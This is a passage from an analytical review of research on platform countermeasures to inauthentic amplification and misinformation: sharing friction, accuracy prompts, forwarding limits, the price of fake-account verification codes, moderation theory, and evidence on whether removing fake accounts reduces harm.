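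Other friction applies only to accounts that are new or that the platform has flagged. The platform may limit how often they post, ask for a phone number or identity document, or show their posts to fewer people. This spares most users, but friction for flagged accounts is only as well targeted as the detector that flags them. A limit on new accounts needs no detector but also restricts legitimate newcomers. Identity checks burden some people much more than others. For example, a dissident who posts under a pseudonym may not dare to submit a photo of their passport.

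### Twitter's extra step before a retweet

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the American presidential election, Twitter added a step to retweeting. When users pressed the retweet button, Twitter prompted them to write a quote tweet, which adds the user's own comment to the post. If they left the comment box empty, the post went out as an ordinary retweet.

According to Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020), retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, and the two together fell by 20%. For these percentages to be consistent, there must have been fewer than one quote tweet for every ten retweets before the change, so the additional quote tweets replaced only a small part of the lost retweets. Twitter concluded that the overall drop in sharing had slowed the spread of misleading information, but gave no evidence that shares of misleading posts had fallen more than shares of other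 posts. If 50 of every 1,000 shares are misleading and all sharing falls by 20%, people will see 40 misleading shares instead of 50, but these will still make up 5% of the total.

Twitter had also hoped that people would add their own thoughts, but they mostly didn't, so it restored the old button on 16 December. Of the additional quote tweets, 45% contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of affordance on deliberation when retweeting*, independently found that users took more time before quoting a tweet, but their comments were not longer, better argued or more responsive to others than before. They may have taken more time simply because quoting is more work than retweeting. Only people who had often written quote tweets before the change became more thoughtful.

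*Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) provides the best evidence about which posts lost the most retweets. It analysed more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. Retweets of these outlets fell by over 15% on average. Outlets with a poor record for accuracy lost no more than the others, and perhaps less. But left-wing outlets lost about 20% of their retweets, while right-wing outlets lost only 5%.

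Ershov and Morales tested and rejected several explanations for this gap, including differences in how many bots shared each outlet's tweets. They concluded that conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. The same pattern appeared in college football, where teams in mainly Republican counties lost fewer retweets than teams in Democratic ones. The change also reduced visits from Twitter to the outlets' websites, especially the liberal ones. The prompt was the same for everyone and did not depend on what a post said, but it still affected one political side more than the other.

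### Reminders to think about accuracy

A platform can also remind people to consider whether something is true without telling them whether it is. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) tested such reminders as advertisements in users' feeds. They are a borderline case of friction, because people could scroll past them and share as quickly as before. But the researchers randomly chose who saw them, so the evidence of cause and effect is stronger than in a comparison of Twitter before and after a change.

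Meta ran the larger of the two experiments, on 33 million Facebook users. Over three weeks, it showed one group reminders, such as tips on critical thinking or a nine-second video, in place of an average of 3.2 advertisements per person. The other group saw ordinary advertisements. The researchers checked who shared misinformation in the hour after the first reminder. They counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a representative group of users or Facebook's software had flagged it.

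Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the reminder reduced the probability of sharing more within the hour by a relative 2.6%. The published estimates imply that roughly 220 in every 10,000 of these people would have shared misinformation in that hour without the reminder, and that it stopped about six of them. Across all users the reduction was 1.8%, with no detectable change among those who hadn't shared misinformation the week before. Over the three weeks, there was no significant effect in any group.

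The reminders appeared to be selective, unlike Twitter's extra step. Users who had recently shared misinformation shared about 3% fewer misinformation posts, without a detectable drop in their other posts. The second experiment, on 75,763 Twitter users, tested whether more frequent reminders would help. Users in the treatment group saw about three a day for at least eight days. Among active users who had recently shared low-quality material, the probability of sharing more of it fell by 3.7% to 6.3%. In this experiment, the researchers judged the quality of websites, not of individual posts.

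Reminders are unlikely to affect manipulators. Lin and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments, reminders reduced sharing only of claims that people already thought were inaccurate. They help people who would rather share true things but weren't paying attention. They don't help with an operator, who is already paying attention, or a sincere believer, who has no doubts about the claim. At best, fewer genuine users would pass on an operator's message, while the fake accounts would carry on as before.

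The experiments also show that a platform may need to judge whether posts are true to evaluate an intervention, even if it can run the intervention without doing so. Meta could send the reminders without judging any posts, but it needed fact-checkers, users' ratings and a misinformation classifier to find out whether the reminders worked. A platform that stopped judging truth altogether could still count shares, as Twitter did, but it couldn't tell whether shares of misleading posts had fallen more than other shares.

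*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (Suzuki and Inaba, 2025) tested pop-ups designed to appear when someone is about to share an angry post. Some showed a chart of the emotions in the post with a suggestion for calming down, such as imagining one's followers smiling. The test posts imitated disinformation from the 2016 American election. All the pop-ups made participants less willing to share the disinformation, but the study surveyed intentions, and people may behave differently on a real platform. The system would also have to measure the anger in each post, so it would depend on the post's content, though not on whether the post is true.

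Two field studies published in 2025 found no effect from inoculation, a related method that aims to prepare people for a deceptive technique before they meet it. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, targeted 967,640 Twitter users with either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one. The video about manipulation didn't noticeably change what people posted or retweeted.

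However, Twitter matched advertisements to users so loosely that only about 7.5% of the people targeted saw the videos. If the inoculation video had reduced sharing by 4% among those who saw it, the average for everyone targeted would have fallen by just 0.3%, so the studies don't show that such videos fail. They are more useful as a warning about method, because Roozenbeek and colleagues found that measuring the effect over one hour, six hours or a day could give different and even opposite results, each statistically significant. The one-hour result from Facebook is less vulnerable to this problem, because the sample was much larger and the researchers knew when each person's advertisement had appeared. But the effect may not last beyond that hour.

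### Forwarding limits

WhatsApp uses a stronger kind of friction. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), an earlier version of Jahn and colleagues' 2025 paper, describes how WhatsApp limited forwarding a message to five contacts at a time. A sender can forward it again to five more, so the limit slows forwarding without stopping it. Enforcing the limit requires only counting recipients, so it works for a service that can't read its users' messages.

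The argument that such limits improve accuracy as well as reducing volume comes from a mathematical model by Jackson and colleagues, summarised by Jahn and colleagues. It assumes that a message may change, by accident or on purpose, each time somebody passes it on. In the model, limiting how many times a message can be forwarded, or how many people can receive it, raises the ratio of true messages to false ones.

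Limiting the number of times a message can be forwarded in a chain removes the copies most likely to be wrong. Suppose each forwarding has a 10% chance of corrupting a true message. After three steps, 73% of the copies are still intact, but after ten steps only 35% are. Limiting the number of recipients also helps, because late copies become a smaller share of the total. Over three rounds of forwarding, the last round produces 90% of the copies (1,000 of 1,110) if everyone forwards the message to ten new people, and 81% (125 of 155) if everyone forwards it to five.

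This reasoning applies to rumours that people distort as they spread them. If an operator writes a false message, it is false from the start, so the number of times people have forwarded it isn't evidence of its accuracy. A limit would still reduce its reach, from 1,110 copies to 155 in the example, if nobody forwarded it more than once. But the operator can compensate by using more accounts. Under a limit of five, 200 accounts can still reach 1,000 people by forwarding the message once each.

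### What the simulations assume

Platforms publish little about how they test friction, so researchers often use simulations. Jahn and colleagues simulated a network of users who follow one another and see a short feed of posts. Each time a user becomes active, they are equally likely to write a new post or try to reshare one from their feed. Friction blocks a proportion of these reshares. If a reshare isn't blocked, the user usually picks one of the more engaging posts.

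In the simulation, friction alone reduced the number of posts but didn't raise their average quality. This follows almost directly from the design, which blocked reshares regardless of quality and set each post's quality independently of how engaging it was. Real users might give up on sharing a doubtful post sooner than a good one, and then friction alone would help, but the figures for news outlets on Twitter don't show this.

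The researchers then assumed that a user who saw a prompt might learn from it and choose posts by their quality the next time. When friction blocked 10% of attempts to reshare and users always learned, the average quality of posts rose by more than a third. More friction brought no further improvement, because it also blocked reshares by users who had learned to choose well.

The simulation can't show whether prompts teach people anything, and the one-word comments on Twitter are not encouraging. The researchers still had to test the idea on people, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025). The simulation also has no separate category for fake accounts, whose operators would have no reason to learn from a quiz about honest behaviour.

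In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) modelled Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. Their model first estimates which posts each user sees (exposure), then which of those they retweet (engagement). The researchers fitted it to each month of data, then altered one stage to estimate what would have happened under a different policy.

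Pisani and colleagues simulated accuracy prompts by changing the engagement stage. The prompts reduced retweets by 0.3 per user per month and had practically no effect on how far the audience was divided into separate groups. Simulating a chronological feed, by changing the exposure stage, reduced retweets by 1.5 per user, but spread people's attention over more sources and made the groups less separate. The researchers conclude that, for the measures they tested, changing what people see affects the structure of the debate more than changing how people respond.

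The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the prompts affected only retweets of untrustworthy sources while the feed affected everything. The researchers also assumed that prompts would cut those retweets by 10%, a figure from experiments that asked people what they intended to share. The Facebook trial measured a reduction of 2.6% among the most relevant users, for one hour, so the simulation may overstate even the small effect it found for prompts. The model gives some reason to think that reducing an account's reach would do more than prompting its audience, but the researchers didn't simulate reduced reach or any obstacle to sharing.

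### Hardly any evidence about fake accounts

None of these studies isolates the effect of friction on inorganic amplification. The experiments on Facebook and Twitter measured misinformation and low-quality links, and real people may have shared much of this content. Ershov and Morales counted retweets of news outlets and considered bots only as a possible explanation for the political gap. The simulations didn't include fake accounts as a separate group.

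Friction could reduce total sharing while increasing the proportion that comes from fake accounts. Suppose fake accounts produce 100 of 1,000 shares. If an extra step reduces the total to 800 but the fake accounts are automated and don't slow down, their proportion rises from 10% to 12.5%. Twitter's figures fit this outcome as well as they fit the opposite one, in which friction mainly stopped the bots.

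A platform could test whether friction limits the visibility of fake accounts by applying it to a random half of the accounts it suspects. It would then use login records to identify the fake accounts in both halves and compare how much visibility those in each half gained. It should also measure how many genuine users stopped posting in the half that faced friction.

### How accounts get round targeted friction

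Limits on suspicious accounts target manipulation more directly, but operators can adapt to them. Twitter, for example, capped automated posting. An operator who wants to publish 10,000 posts a day would need 20 accounts if the daily cap were 500 posts per account, and 200 if the platform lowered it to 50. The cap therefore limits the operator only to the extent that opening more accounts is slow or expensive.

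An operator who already has an audience may not need more accounts. Jahn and colleagues report that when Facebook reduced the reach of repeat offenders, engagement with them fell at first, but the offenders could make up for this by posting more and gaining followers. They could also get the limit lifted by deleting the posts fact-checkers had flagged. An operator whose account Facebook demoted for its behaviour could similarly post more or briefly behave better.

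Friction on one action may also push people towards another. During the 2020 election, Twitter disabled retweets of a post by Donald Trump that it judged to have broken its rules. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Examining Twitter's policy against election-related misinformation in action* reports that retweeting stopped abruptly, but Trump's supporters began quoting the post instead. These were presumably mostly real people with no training in evasion, and a professional operator would be at least as likely to find the alternative.

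### The price of a fake account

Most platforms send a code by text message to a phone number before they open an account. This is supposed to show that a person is registering, but businesses known as SIM farms keep thousands of SIM cards and sell the use of their numbers to receive codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

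| Country of the phone number | Average price of one code | Price of 1,000 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Prices also vary by platform, with a global average of about $0.10 for X and Instagram, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. At X's average price, one code for each bot in the network of 1,140 that used ChatGPT would have cost about $114 in total.

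A working account costs more on average than a single code, because some codes fail. When the researchers tried to register American Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked only 21% of the time, while those from another worked over 90% of the time. Part of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms block many of the cheap virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk, but they have much more trouble telling a physical SIM card in a farm from one in an ordinary person's phone.

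Raising these prices should deter manipulators more than genuine users, because manipulators need many more accounts. At five dollars per account, one person would pay little, but a network of 10,000 accounts would cost $50,000. This would probably deter a spammer who earns a few cents from each account. It might not deter a government, which doesn't need to earn the money back, as Facebook's security staff observed in 2017. If the price is high because the law requires identification for every SIM card, everyone who buys one bears the burden, including people who never use social media.

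There is little direct evidence that higher prices reduce manipulation. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, thinks expensive SIM cards are "likely to suppress rates of malicious online activity", but this is an inference, because the index measures what codes cost and how many are for sale, not what people do with the accounts.

High prices can even be a sign of more manipulation, because demand raises prices. The researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of codes rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They think influence operations probably caused the increase. A simple comparison of prices and fake activity could therefore make it look as if expensive accounts encourage manipulation. To measure deterrence, researchers would need a case in which something other than demand raised the price, such as a new law, and an independent count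 of fake activity before and after.

Britain may provide such a case. In April 2025 it became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, and the Cambridge team says the index could track the law's effects. But if British numbers become more expensive, buyers might just switch to numbers from other countries. On Facebook and Instagram, where the team found no link between prices and elections, an operator can register an account in one country and use it to influence another. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to seem local needs a local number.

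Sellers adapted after Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others. By September 2025 they had stopped offering Russian numbers, but those based in Russia still supplied numbers from other countries. The Cambridge team suggests that platforms label accounts with their country of origin, as X has begun to do. This would make a cheap foreign number less useful to someone posing as a local voter, although many of the sellers also offer ways to disguise an account's location.

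### What a moderator can guarantee

Readers, like operators, can get round moderation, because they can ignore it. *Robust Content Moderation* (Kominers and Shapiro, 2026) examines what a moderator can achieve however readers respond. In its model, a sender posts something, a moderator can block, label or change the post, and a reader who doesn't know some fact about the world decides what to do. A policy is "robustly effective" if it changes the outcome in a way that no change in the reader's response could undo.

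Kominers and Shapiro show that only a policy that removes information can be robustly effective. Suppose a protest will begin at either six or eight o'clock, and a post always gives the correct time. If the moderator labels the post "disputed" in both cases, readers can ignore the label and turn up on time. If the moderator blocks the post only when the protest is at six, readers who know this policy can work out the time from the missing post. If the moderator blocks the post in both cases, readers can't learn the time from it, and they can all arrive on time only by luck.

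The general argument uses a theorem about information that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. Let M be the messages readers would receive without moderation, and M′ the messages they receive with it. Suppose a rule G turns M′ back into M without using any other knowledge of the facts. G may include random choices, as long as it reproduces M with the right probabilities whatever the facts are. Readers can then apply G to what they see and act exactly as they would have without moderation. The policy can guarantee a different outcome only if no such rule exists.

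If a sender would call a vaccine dangerous whatever the evidence showed, the claim contains no information about the vaccine. Deleting it removes nothing that could have helped readers learn the truth, so they can still refuse the vaccine, as they would have after reading it. The same applies to a slogan that a network of fake accounts would post regardless of the facts, so even deleting every copy might not change how readers behave.

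This result concerns guarantees and doesn't predict how people will behave. Twitter's extra step left every post available and still reduced sharing by about a fifth. Kominers and Shapiro themselves cite survey experiments in which people found statements less credible after fact-checkers flagged them, even if they had little trust in fact-checkers.

The economists suggest that fact-checking has been short-lived on some platforms partly because distrustful users can disregard it. But users can also dismiss a pop-up or type one word into a comment box, so this isn't a reason to prefer friction to fact-checking. A forwarding limit is different because it prevents some people from receiving the message at all. This can guarantee a change for them if the message contained something they couldn't learn elsewhere, which would be true of the time of a protest but seldom of an operator's slogan.

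### Flooding

Kominers and Shapiro apply the same reasoning to "flooding the zone", or filling public discussion with so many messages that people miss the important ones. They treat the person who floods as a kind of moderator because, if people have limited attention, a flood can remove information as effectively as censorship.

If economists find signs of a recession, a political leader could hide the news with messages about an entirely different subject, provided they attract so much attention that readers never see the economists' findings. Messages denying the recession wouldn't hide the news, because they would reveal what the economists believe. The distracting messages could all be true and harmless and work just as well, leaving a fact-checker with nothing to correct.

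The paper doesn't examine what happens when a platform limits a flood of identical posts, but its reasoning suggests that removing 39 of 40 copies takes away no information about the subject, because people can still read the remaining one. The removal might still weaken belief in the claim, since people tend to believe what they have read repeatedly, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

The limit may also make room in people's feeds for the report about the recession. Readers could then act on information that the flood had hidden, though they might not read or believe it. The person who floods has an easier task, because hiding the report is enough to stop readers from acting on it.

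## Removing accounts and measuring harm

When a platform is sure that accounts are fake, it usually removes them instead of slowing them down. Companies then announce how many they removed, but that number measures how much enforcement they did. Supporting the fourth premise, that acting on behavioural traces reduces harm, requires evidence of what changed for other users.

### From activity to conduct

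A political campaign run through fake accounts has to get through four stages to change what people do:

1. Activity: the accounts post, share or comment.
2. Exposure: people see the material, either directly or because somebody else passed it on.
3. Belief: some of those people change their minds, or become surer of what they already thought.
4. Conduct: some of them act differently, for instance by staying at home on election day.

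Reach, persuasion and changed votes each need separate evidence. If a network's posts reach 100,000 people, 1% of them change their minds, and a tenth of those change their vote, the campaign has changed 100 votes. An investigator who counts only posts or views can't distinguish this campaign from one that reached as many people but persuaded nobody.

Some harms don't depend on changing anyone's political beliefs. Fake shares can distort a popularity count, as repeated reposts did on X, and lead a ranking system to promote a post or a journalist to report a trend that doesn't exist. A group can drive a reporter off a platform by flooding her with abuse, without persuading anyone. Fraudsters deceive their victims about a payment or a product, so surveys of political opinion won't detect the damage.

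Fake engagement might also change what genuine people post. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people learn from ranking systems which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. If fake accounts help certain messages spread, genuine users may learn to post similar ones. This is only a possibility, since Clementson's argument is about ranking in general, but a study of readers' beliefs would miss the effect if it exists.

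### Tweets that nobody liked

On 26 October 2022 Twitter gave researchers data on six networks of fake accounts that had posted about the American midterm elections. Technical evidence linked three of them to China and three to Iran. In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) found that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had no likes.

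A tweet without likes may still have had readers, since most readers don't react. Many of the tweets were also retweets, and likes on a retweet normally go to the original author. But other figures suggest that most of the networks had little success. For example, three accounts posing as left-leaning Floridians never got more than 78 likes on a tweet.

One network of 16 accounts, mostly posing as liberal opponents of Donald Trump, did much better, receiving nearly 1.36 million likes for 24,579 tweets, an average of 55 each. The network used hashtags from circles whose members follow anyone on their own side, and one account gained 24,319 followers. Several dozen of that account's tweets drew more than 5,000 reactions each.

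Likes can also understate the influence an account has through other people. An account called 10Votes81 posed as a progressive campaign group and had only 2,244 followers, but John Fetterman, then a Senate candidate, was among those who replied to thank it for its support. A Texas candidate for county commissioner shared its endorsement on Facebook, and a Washington television station quoted one of its tweets. The account's operators also appear to have moderated a political forum on Reddit. They had gained a little influence over people with larger audiences, though none of this proves that they changed a vote.

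DiResta and colleagues credited Twitter's staff with stopping the networks before they reached many people. If that is right, the poor engagement is partly a result of enforcement, so it isn't evidence that enforcement was unnecessary. But some of the accounts had been active since 2020 or 2021, which gave them plenty of time to find an audience.

DiResta returned to the case in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026), after X announced the removal of a Chinese bot farm in August 2026, and wrote that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*".

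### Who saw the networks in 2020

Outside researchers usually have to rely on likes and shares because only the platform knows who saw a post. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Meta's own data on views to study 49 networks that the company had removed. Thirteen fell under Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and the other 36 used politics mainly to make money, often by drawing people to websites full of advertising.

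Between late June 2020 and mid-February 2021, at least 37 million American adults on Facebook saw something from these networks, about 15% of active users. On Instagram, 3 million people saw the networks' posts, though some of them may also be in the Facebook count. The networks seeking money reached more Facebook users (27.7 million) than the others (15.3 million).

Most of these people saw very little of the material. Viewers on Facebook saw an average of about five items each over nearly eight months, though a small group saw far more. Among survey participants who saw any of the material in the 41 days before the election, it made up 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook.

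Three networks accounted for more than 70% of all the people reached, while eight reached fewer than 1,000 people each on Facebook. The number of networks a platform removes is therefore a poor measure of the exposure it prevents, since removing one large network early could prevent more than removing 40 small ones.

The network with the most viewers belonged to Rally Forge, the marketing firm that paid teenagers in Arizona to post. Its accounts reached 1.3 million Facebook users directly, but 13 million saw its posts through reshares by unaffiliated accounts. Across all the networks, only 5.7% of the people who saw the material on Facebook reshared any of it. The figures leave out comments, which Rally Forge used heavily, so its actual reach was larger.

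Because so much of the exposure came through genuine users, the timing of a removal matters. If Facebook removes an account before others reshare its posts, it can prevent both the direct and the indirect views, but if it waits a month, most of those views may already have happened. Appel and colleagues also warn that acting only against the networks may not be enough, because it doesn't address why people wanted to share the posts. Some of those people might have shared something similar from a genuine source instead.

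All of these figures depend on Meta. The company decided which accounts belonged to each network, explained little about how, and had not kept all the data. The figures also leave out any networks it never caught.

### Did people change their minds?

The best-known test of the link between exposure and belief is a study of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American users before and during the campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*). They found that 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian accounts.

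The Russian posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations.

The researchers compared each person's answers before the campaign with their answers just before the election. People who had received more Russian posts didn't change their positions on eight policy issues any differently from people who had received fewer, or come to see the candidates as further apart. The central estimate for votes was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

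Trump won Wisconsin, a state Hillary Clinton needed, by 0.77 points, so the interval doesn't quite exclude an effect of that size among Twitter users. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, which would make the effect on the whole electorate much smaller. The study was also observational, so people who received many Russian posts may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

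Eady and colleagues add that a foreign campaign may succeed by provoking a reaction to the interference itself. If people hear that Russia manipulated an election and lose faith in the result, the campaign has done harm even among people who never saw its posts.

Appel and colleagues also had difficulty separating cause from effect. They examined survey participants who had seen posts from two profit-seeking networks, one in Kosovo and one in North Macedonia. These people were worse than others at telling true claims from false ones and clicked on more partisan news. Most of the differences disappeared when the researchers compared them with people of similar politics, age and habits. For example, older Republicans who distrusted the media were more likely both to click on one network's posts and to doubt the election result. The researchers caution that their findings don't establish whether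 the networks had an effect.

### Removing untrustworthy sources from the feed

A randomised experiment avoids this problem because chance decides who sees the material. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports one run on Meta's services around the 2020 election. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher who was not involved, describes its design in an article published by the University of Technology Sydney. Nearly 16,000 people agreed to take part, and for three months Meta removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of them.

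The treatment cut exposure to these sources by about 70% on both Facebook and Instagram. The researchers compared the two halves on ten measures for each service, including whether people believed false claims, how well they told true claims from false ones, how polarised they were and how much they trusted the media. They found no measurable difference on any of the ten. They also found no effect among people who had previously seen a lot of this material, though the estimates for that group were less precise.

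This is better evidence than a survey of people who happened to see certain posts, but the treatment was small. It removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day, and 12 of about 1,050 on Instagram. Most people had seen little content from untrustworthy sources to begin with. On Facebook, 23% of users received nearly 80% of the content from these sources.

The comparison group's feeds weren't typical either. Rizoiu points out that from about early November 2020 Meta used 63 emergency measures to reduce falsehoods for all users. One re-analysis of a companion study estimated that these measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by around 24%. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of cleaning feeds further, among volunteers, over a short period. Their friends' feeds changed only if the friends were also in the treated group, so the experiment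 couldn't detect effects that depend on a whole community seeing less of the same content.

The result is only indirect evidence about behavioural enforcement, because Meta selected the sources by their truthfulness. A source counted as untrustworthy if fact-checkers had caught it posting falsehoods at least twice. The treated feeds could therefore lose a genuine publisher with two false stories but keep a fake account that promoted true ones. The experiment also left all the fake likes and shares on other posts in place. If anything, the result is more direct evidence against demoting sources based on fact-checks, at least as a way of changing beliefs within a few months.

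In a related experiment, Meta hid every reshared post from some volunteers' Facebook feeds for three months around the same election, which removed one route by which fake accounts' posts spread. According to the title of the resulting 2023 paper, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, reshares "amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions". Volunteers without reshares saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but they knew less about the news. The treatment was therefore much broader than a measure against manipulation.

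Appel and colleagues later used this experiment to look for an effect on deceptive networks. People whose feeds contained no reshares and people whose feeds showed the newest posts first both saw less of the networks' material, but both groups also used Facebook less. Too few participants had seen the networks' posts for the researchers to tell whether views of those posts fell more than views of other accounts' posts.

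Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, examined the wider question of whether people who use social media become worse at telling true claims from false ones. The study used two large surveys that followed people over time and tracked their online activity. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in this ability. Fake accounts are only a small part of what people see on these platforms, so an average across all users could easily hide an effect confined to the few who see many of them.

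Based on these studies, fake accounts are unlikely to change many people's political beliefs within a few months. The studies provide much less evidence about small changes, long campaigns or the people who see the most posts from these accounts, and none about harassment and fraud.

### What happened after Twitter's removals in 2021

The largest well-studied removal followed the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts, mostly for promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., *Nature*, 2024) tracked more than 500,000 active users. Misinformation from the suspended accounts fell, and so did misinformation from people who had followed them. Many other accounts that had spread misinformation left Twitter of their own accord.

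The fall among followers is important because a platform gains more from a removal if it also changes what the remaining users share. But McCabe and colleagues couldn't estimate how much of the fall the suspensions caused, because the riot itself may have changed what people posted and the election dispute was ending. Twitter chose the suspended accounts largely for their content, and many belonged to real people, so the study doesn't test the removal of fake accounts.

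Vaccine posts show a similar pattern. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) examined a community of right-wing American leaders that had included Trump's account. After the suspensions, the odds that a post came from this community fell to about a seventh of what earlier data predicted, though the fall later partly reversed. Looking at this community alone makes the policy seem more successful than a wider view might, according to the study.

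Suspended users may also go elsewhere. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (2025) describes earlier research on such removals as inconsistent. Some studies found that people moved to less regulated platforms, where they saw more radical material. A platform that measures only the posts on its own site will count these departures as a success.

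Facebook's removal of hate organisations produced clearer evidence about the audience left behind. In *Disrupting hate*, Meta researchers Thomas and Wahi (2023) studied six cases in which Facebook had removed known members of a banned organisation. They compared changes in each organisation's audience with changes among other users. On average, the audience then viewed and produced less hate content. The people closest to the organisation showed signs of a backlash at first, but became less engaged over time.

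Removing central members can evidently weaken a real community. A network of fake accounts may respond differently, because it has no leaders whom its members would miss and its operator can open new accounts. The typical spam account in the study of Japanese X had been active for less than two days, so its owner probably loses very little when it is removed.

### Bots and people after a change in policy

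*Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn, 2026) examines whether three Twitter policies had lasting effects on bots and humans separately. The researchers collected tweets from 2011 to 2021 that might support any of 81 false claims about cancer, such as that marijuana cures it. They used software to pick out the tweets that did support a claim, and Botometer to estimate whether each account was a bot. They then tested whether monthly numbers had shifted to a new level after Twitter announced each policy.

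| Policy and announcement date | Number of bots | Posts by bots | Humans and their posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing accounts, February 2017 | −84% | −98% | No significant change |
| Reducing visibility, June 2018 | −87% | −86% | No significant change |
| Labels and information, September 2020 | −72% | No significant change | No significant change |

The difference makes sense if bot operators weigh what they gain against what they lose while sincere believers don't. An operator who keeps losing accounts may give up or change topic, but someone who believes that marijuana cures cancer still has a reason to say so.

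However, the results for humans are too imprecise to show that the policies failed. For the removal policy, the published estimate, with its margin of error, ranges from half as many humans spreading these claims to nearly six times as many. The evidence that bots and humans responded differently to the first two policies is stronger than the evidence that humans didn't respond.

The results for bots have a more basic problem because this study of removal left out many of the accounts that Twitter had removed. Twitter had already suspended 14.2% of the accounts supporting the false claims, and another 13.3% no longer existed, so Botometer couldn't score them. The researchers classed about half of the remaining accounts as bots, but the research on supersharers has already given reason to doubt Botometer's classification of individual accounts.

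The researchers also used the dates of general announcements, and Twitter changed in many other ways over the decade. They checked that Google searches for "cancer" had stayed steady, but they had no comparison group unaffected by the policies.

Karami and colleagues also list nine earlier studies of account removal, six of which found a significant effect. But eight of the nine didn't separate bots from humans, and the ninth covered only humans, so these studies can't show whether removing fake accounts works.

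### Estimating influence with simulations

Researchers can't ethically release thousands of fake accounts on a real platform to measure the harm they do, so some simulate it. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) modelled how posts spread through a network based on real data. The researchers assigned each post a level of quality and added inauthentic accounts that shared low-quality posts.

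In the model, fake accounts did the most damage when they infiltrated a community by getting its members to follow them. Flooding the network with appealing low-quality posts increased the damage. Targeting influential or vulnerable people reduced it, perhaps because this limited how many different users the accounts could reach. The infiltration result gives platforms a reason to act against fake accounts that are gaining genuine followers, even if they haven't posted much yet. But the model measures the quality of what people see and share, not how that exposure affects them.

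*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2022) instead simulated the effect of removing accounts that had repeatedly spread misinformation about the 2020 election, some of which had millions of followers. The accounts were selected for this record, not for being fake. The researchers kept each account's identity and timing in the model because a large account that shares a rumour in its first five minutes does more to spread it than a small one that shares it hours later. They concluded that common measures were unlikely to reduce misinformation much on their own but could reduce it substantially in combination.

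*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) tries to measure the influence of coordinated accounts after a post has spread. It treats each post as a tree, with the author at the root and a branch for every retweet. The influence of the coordinated accounts is the number of ordinary accounts that retweeted directly from them. An algorithm then finds the greatest influence that the same number of accounts could have had anywhere in the tree, and the study reports:

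relative influence = observed influence ÷ greatest possible influence

If 12 ordinary accounts retweeted a post directly from coordinated ones, and 120 would have done so under the best arrangement, the relative influence is 0.1. The researchers calculated this for 4,116 posts about the 2019 British election. In the larger trees, the coordinated accounts often achieved only about 10% of the maximum.

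Twitter's data link every retweet to the original author, so they don't show who retweeted from whom. The researchers assumed that each person had retweeted from the most recent retweeter they followed. They also identified coordinated accounts by their similar behaviour, so these accounts may have belonged to enthusiastic party supporters.

The results were different for operations that Twitter had linked to governments. The researchers simulated posts spreading from each operation's accounts, with a 30% chance of passing along each link, and compared this with posts spreading from the same number of accounts at the core of the network. Most of the Iranian operations, and those from Ecuador and Cuba, were better at spreading posts than the core accounts, while Russian, Chinese and Thai operations were generally worse.

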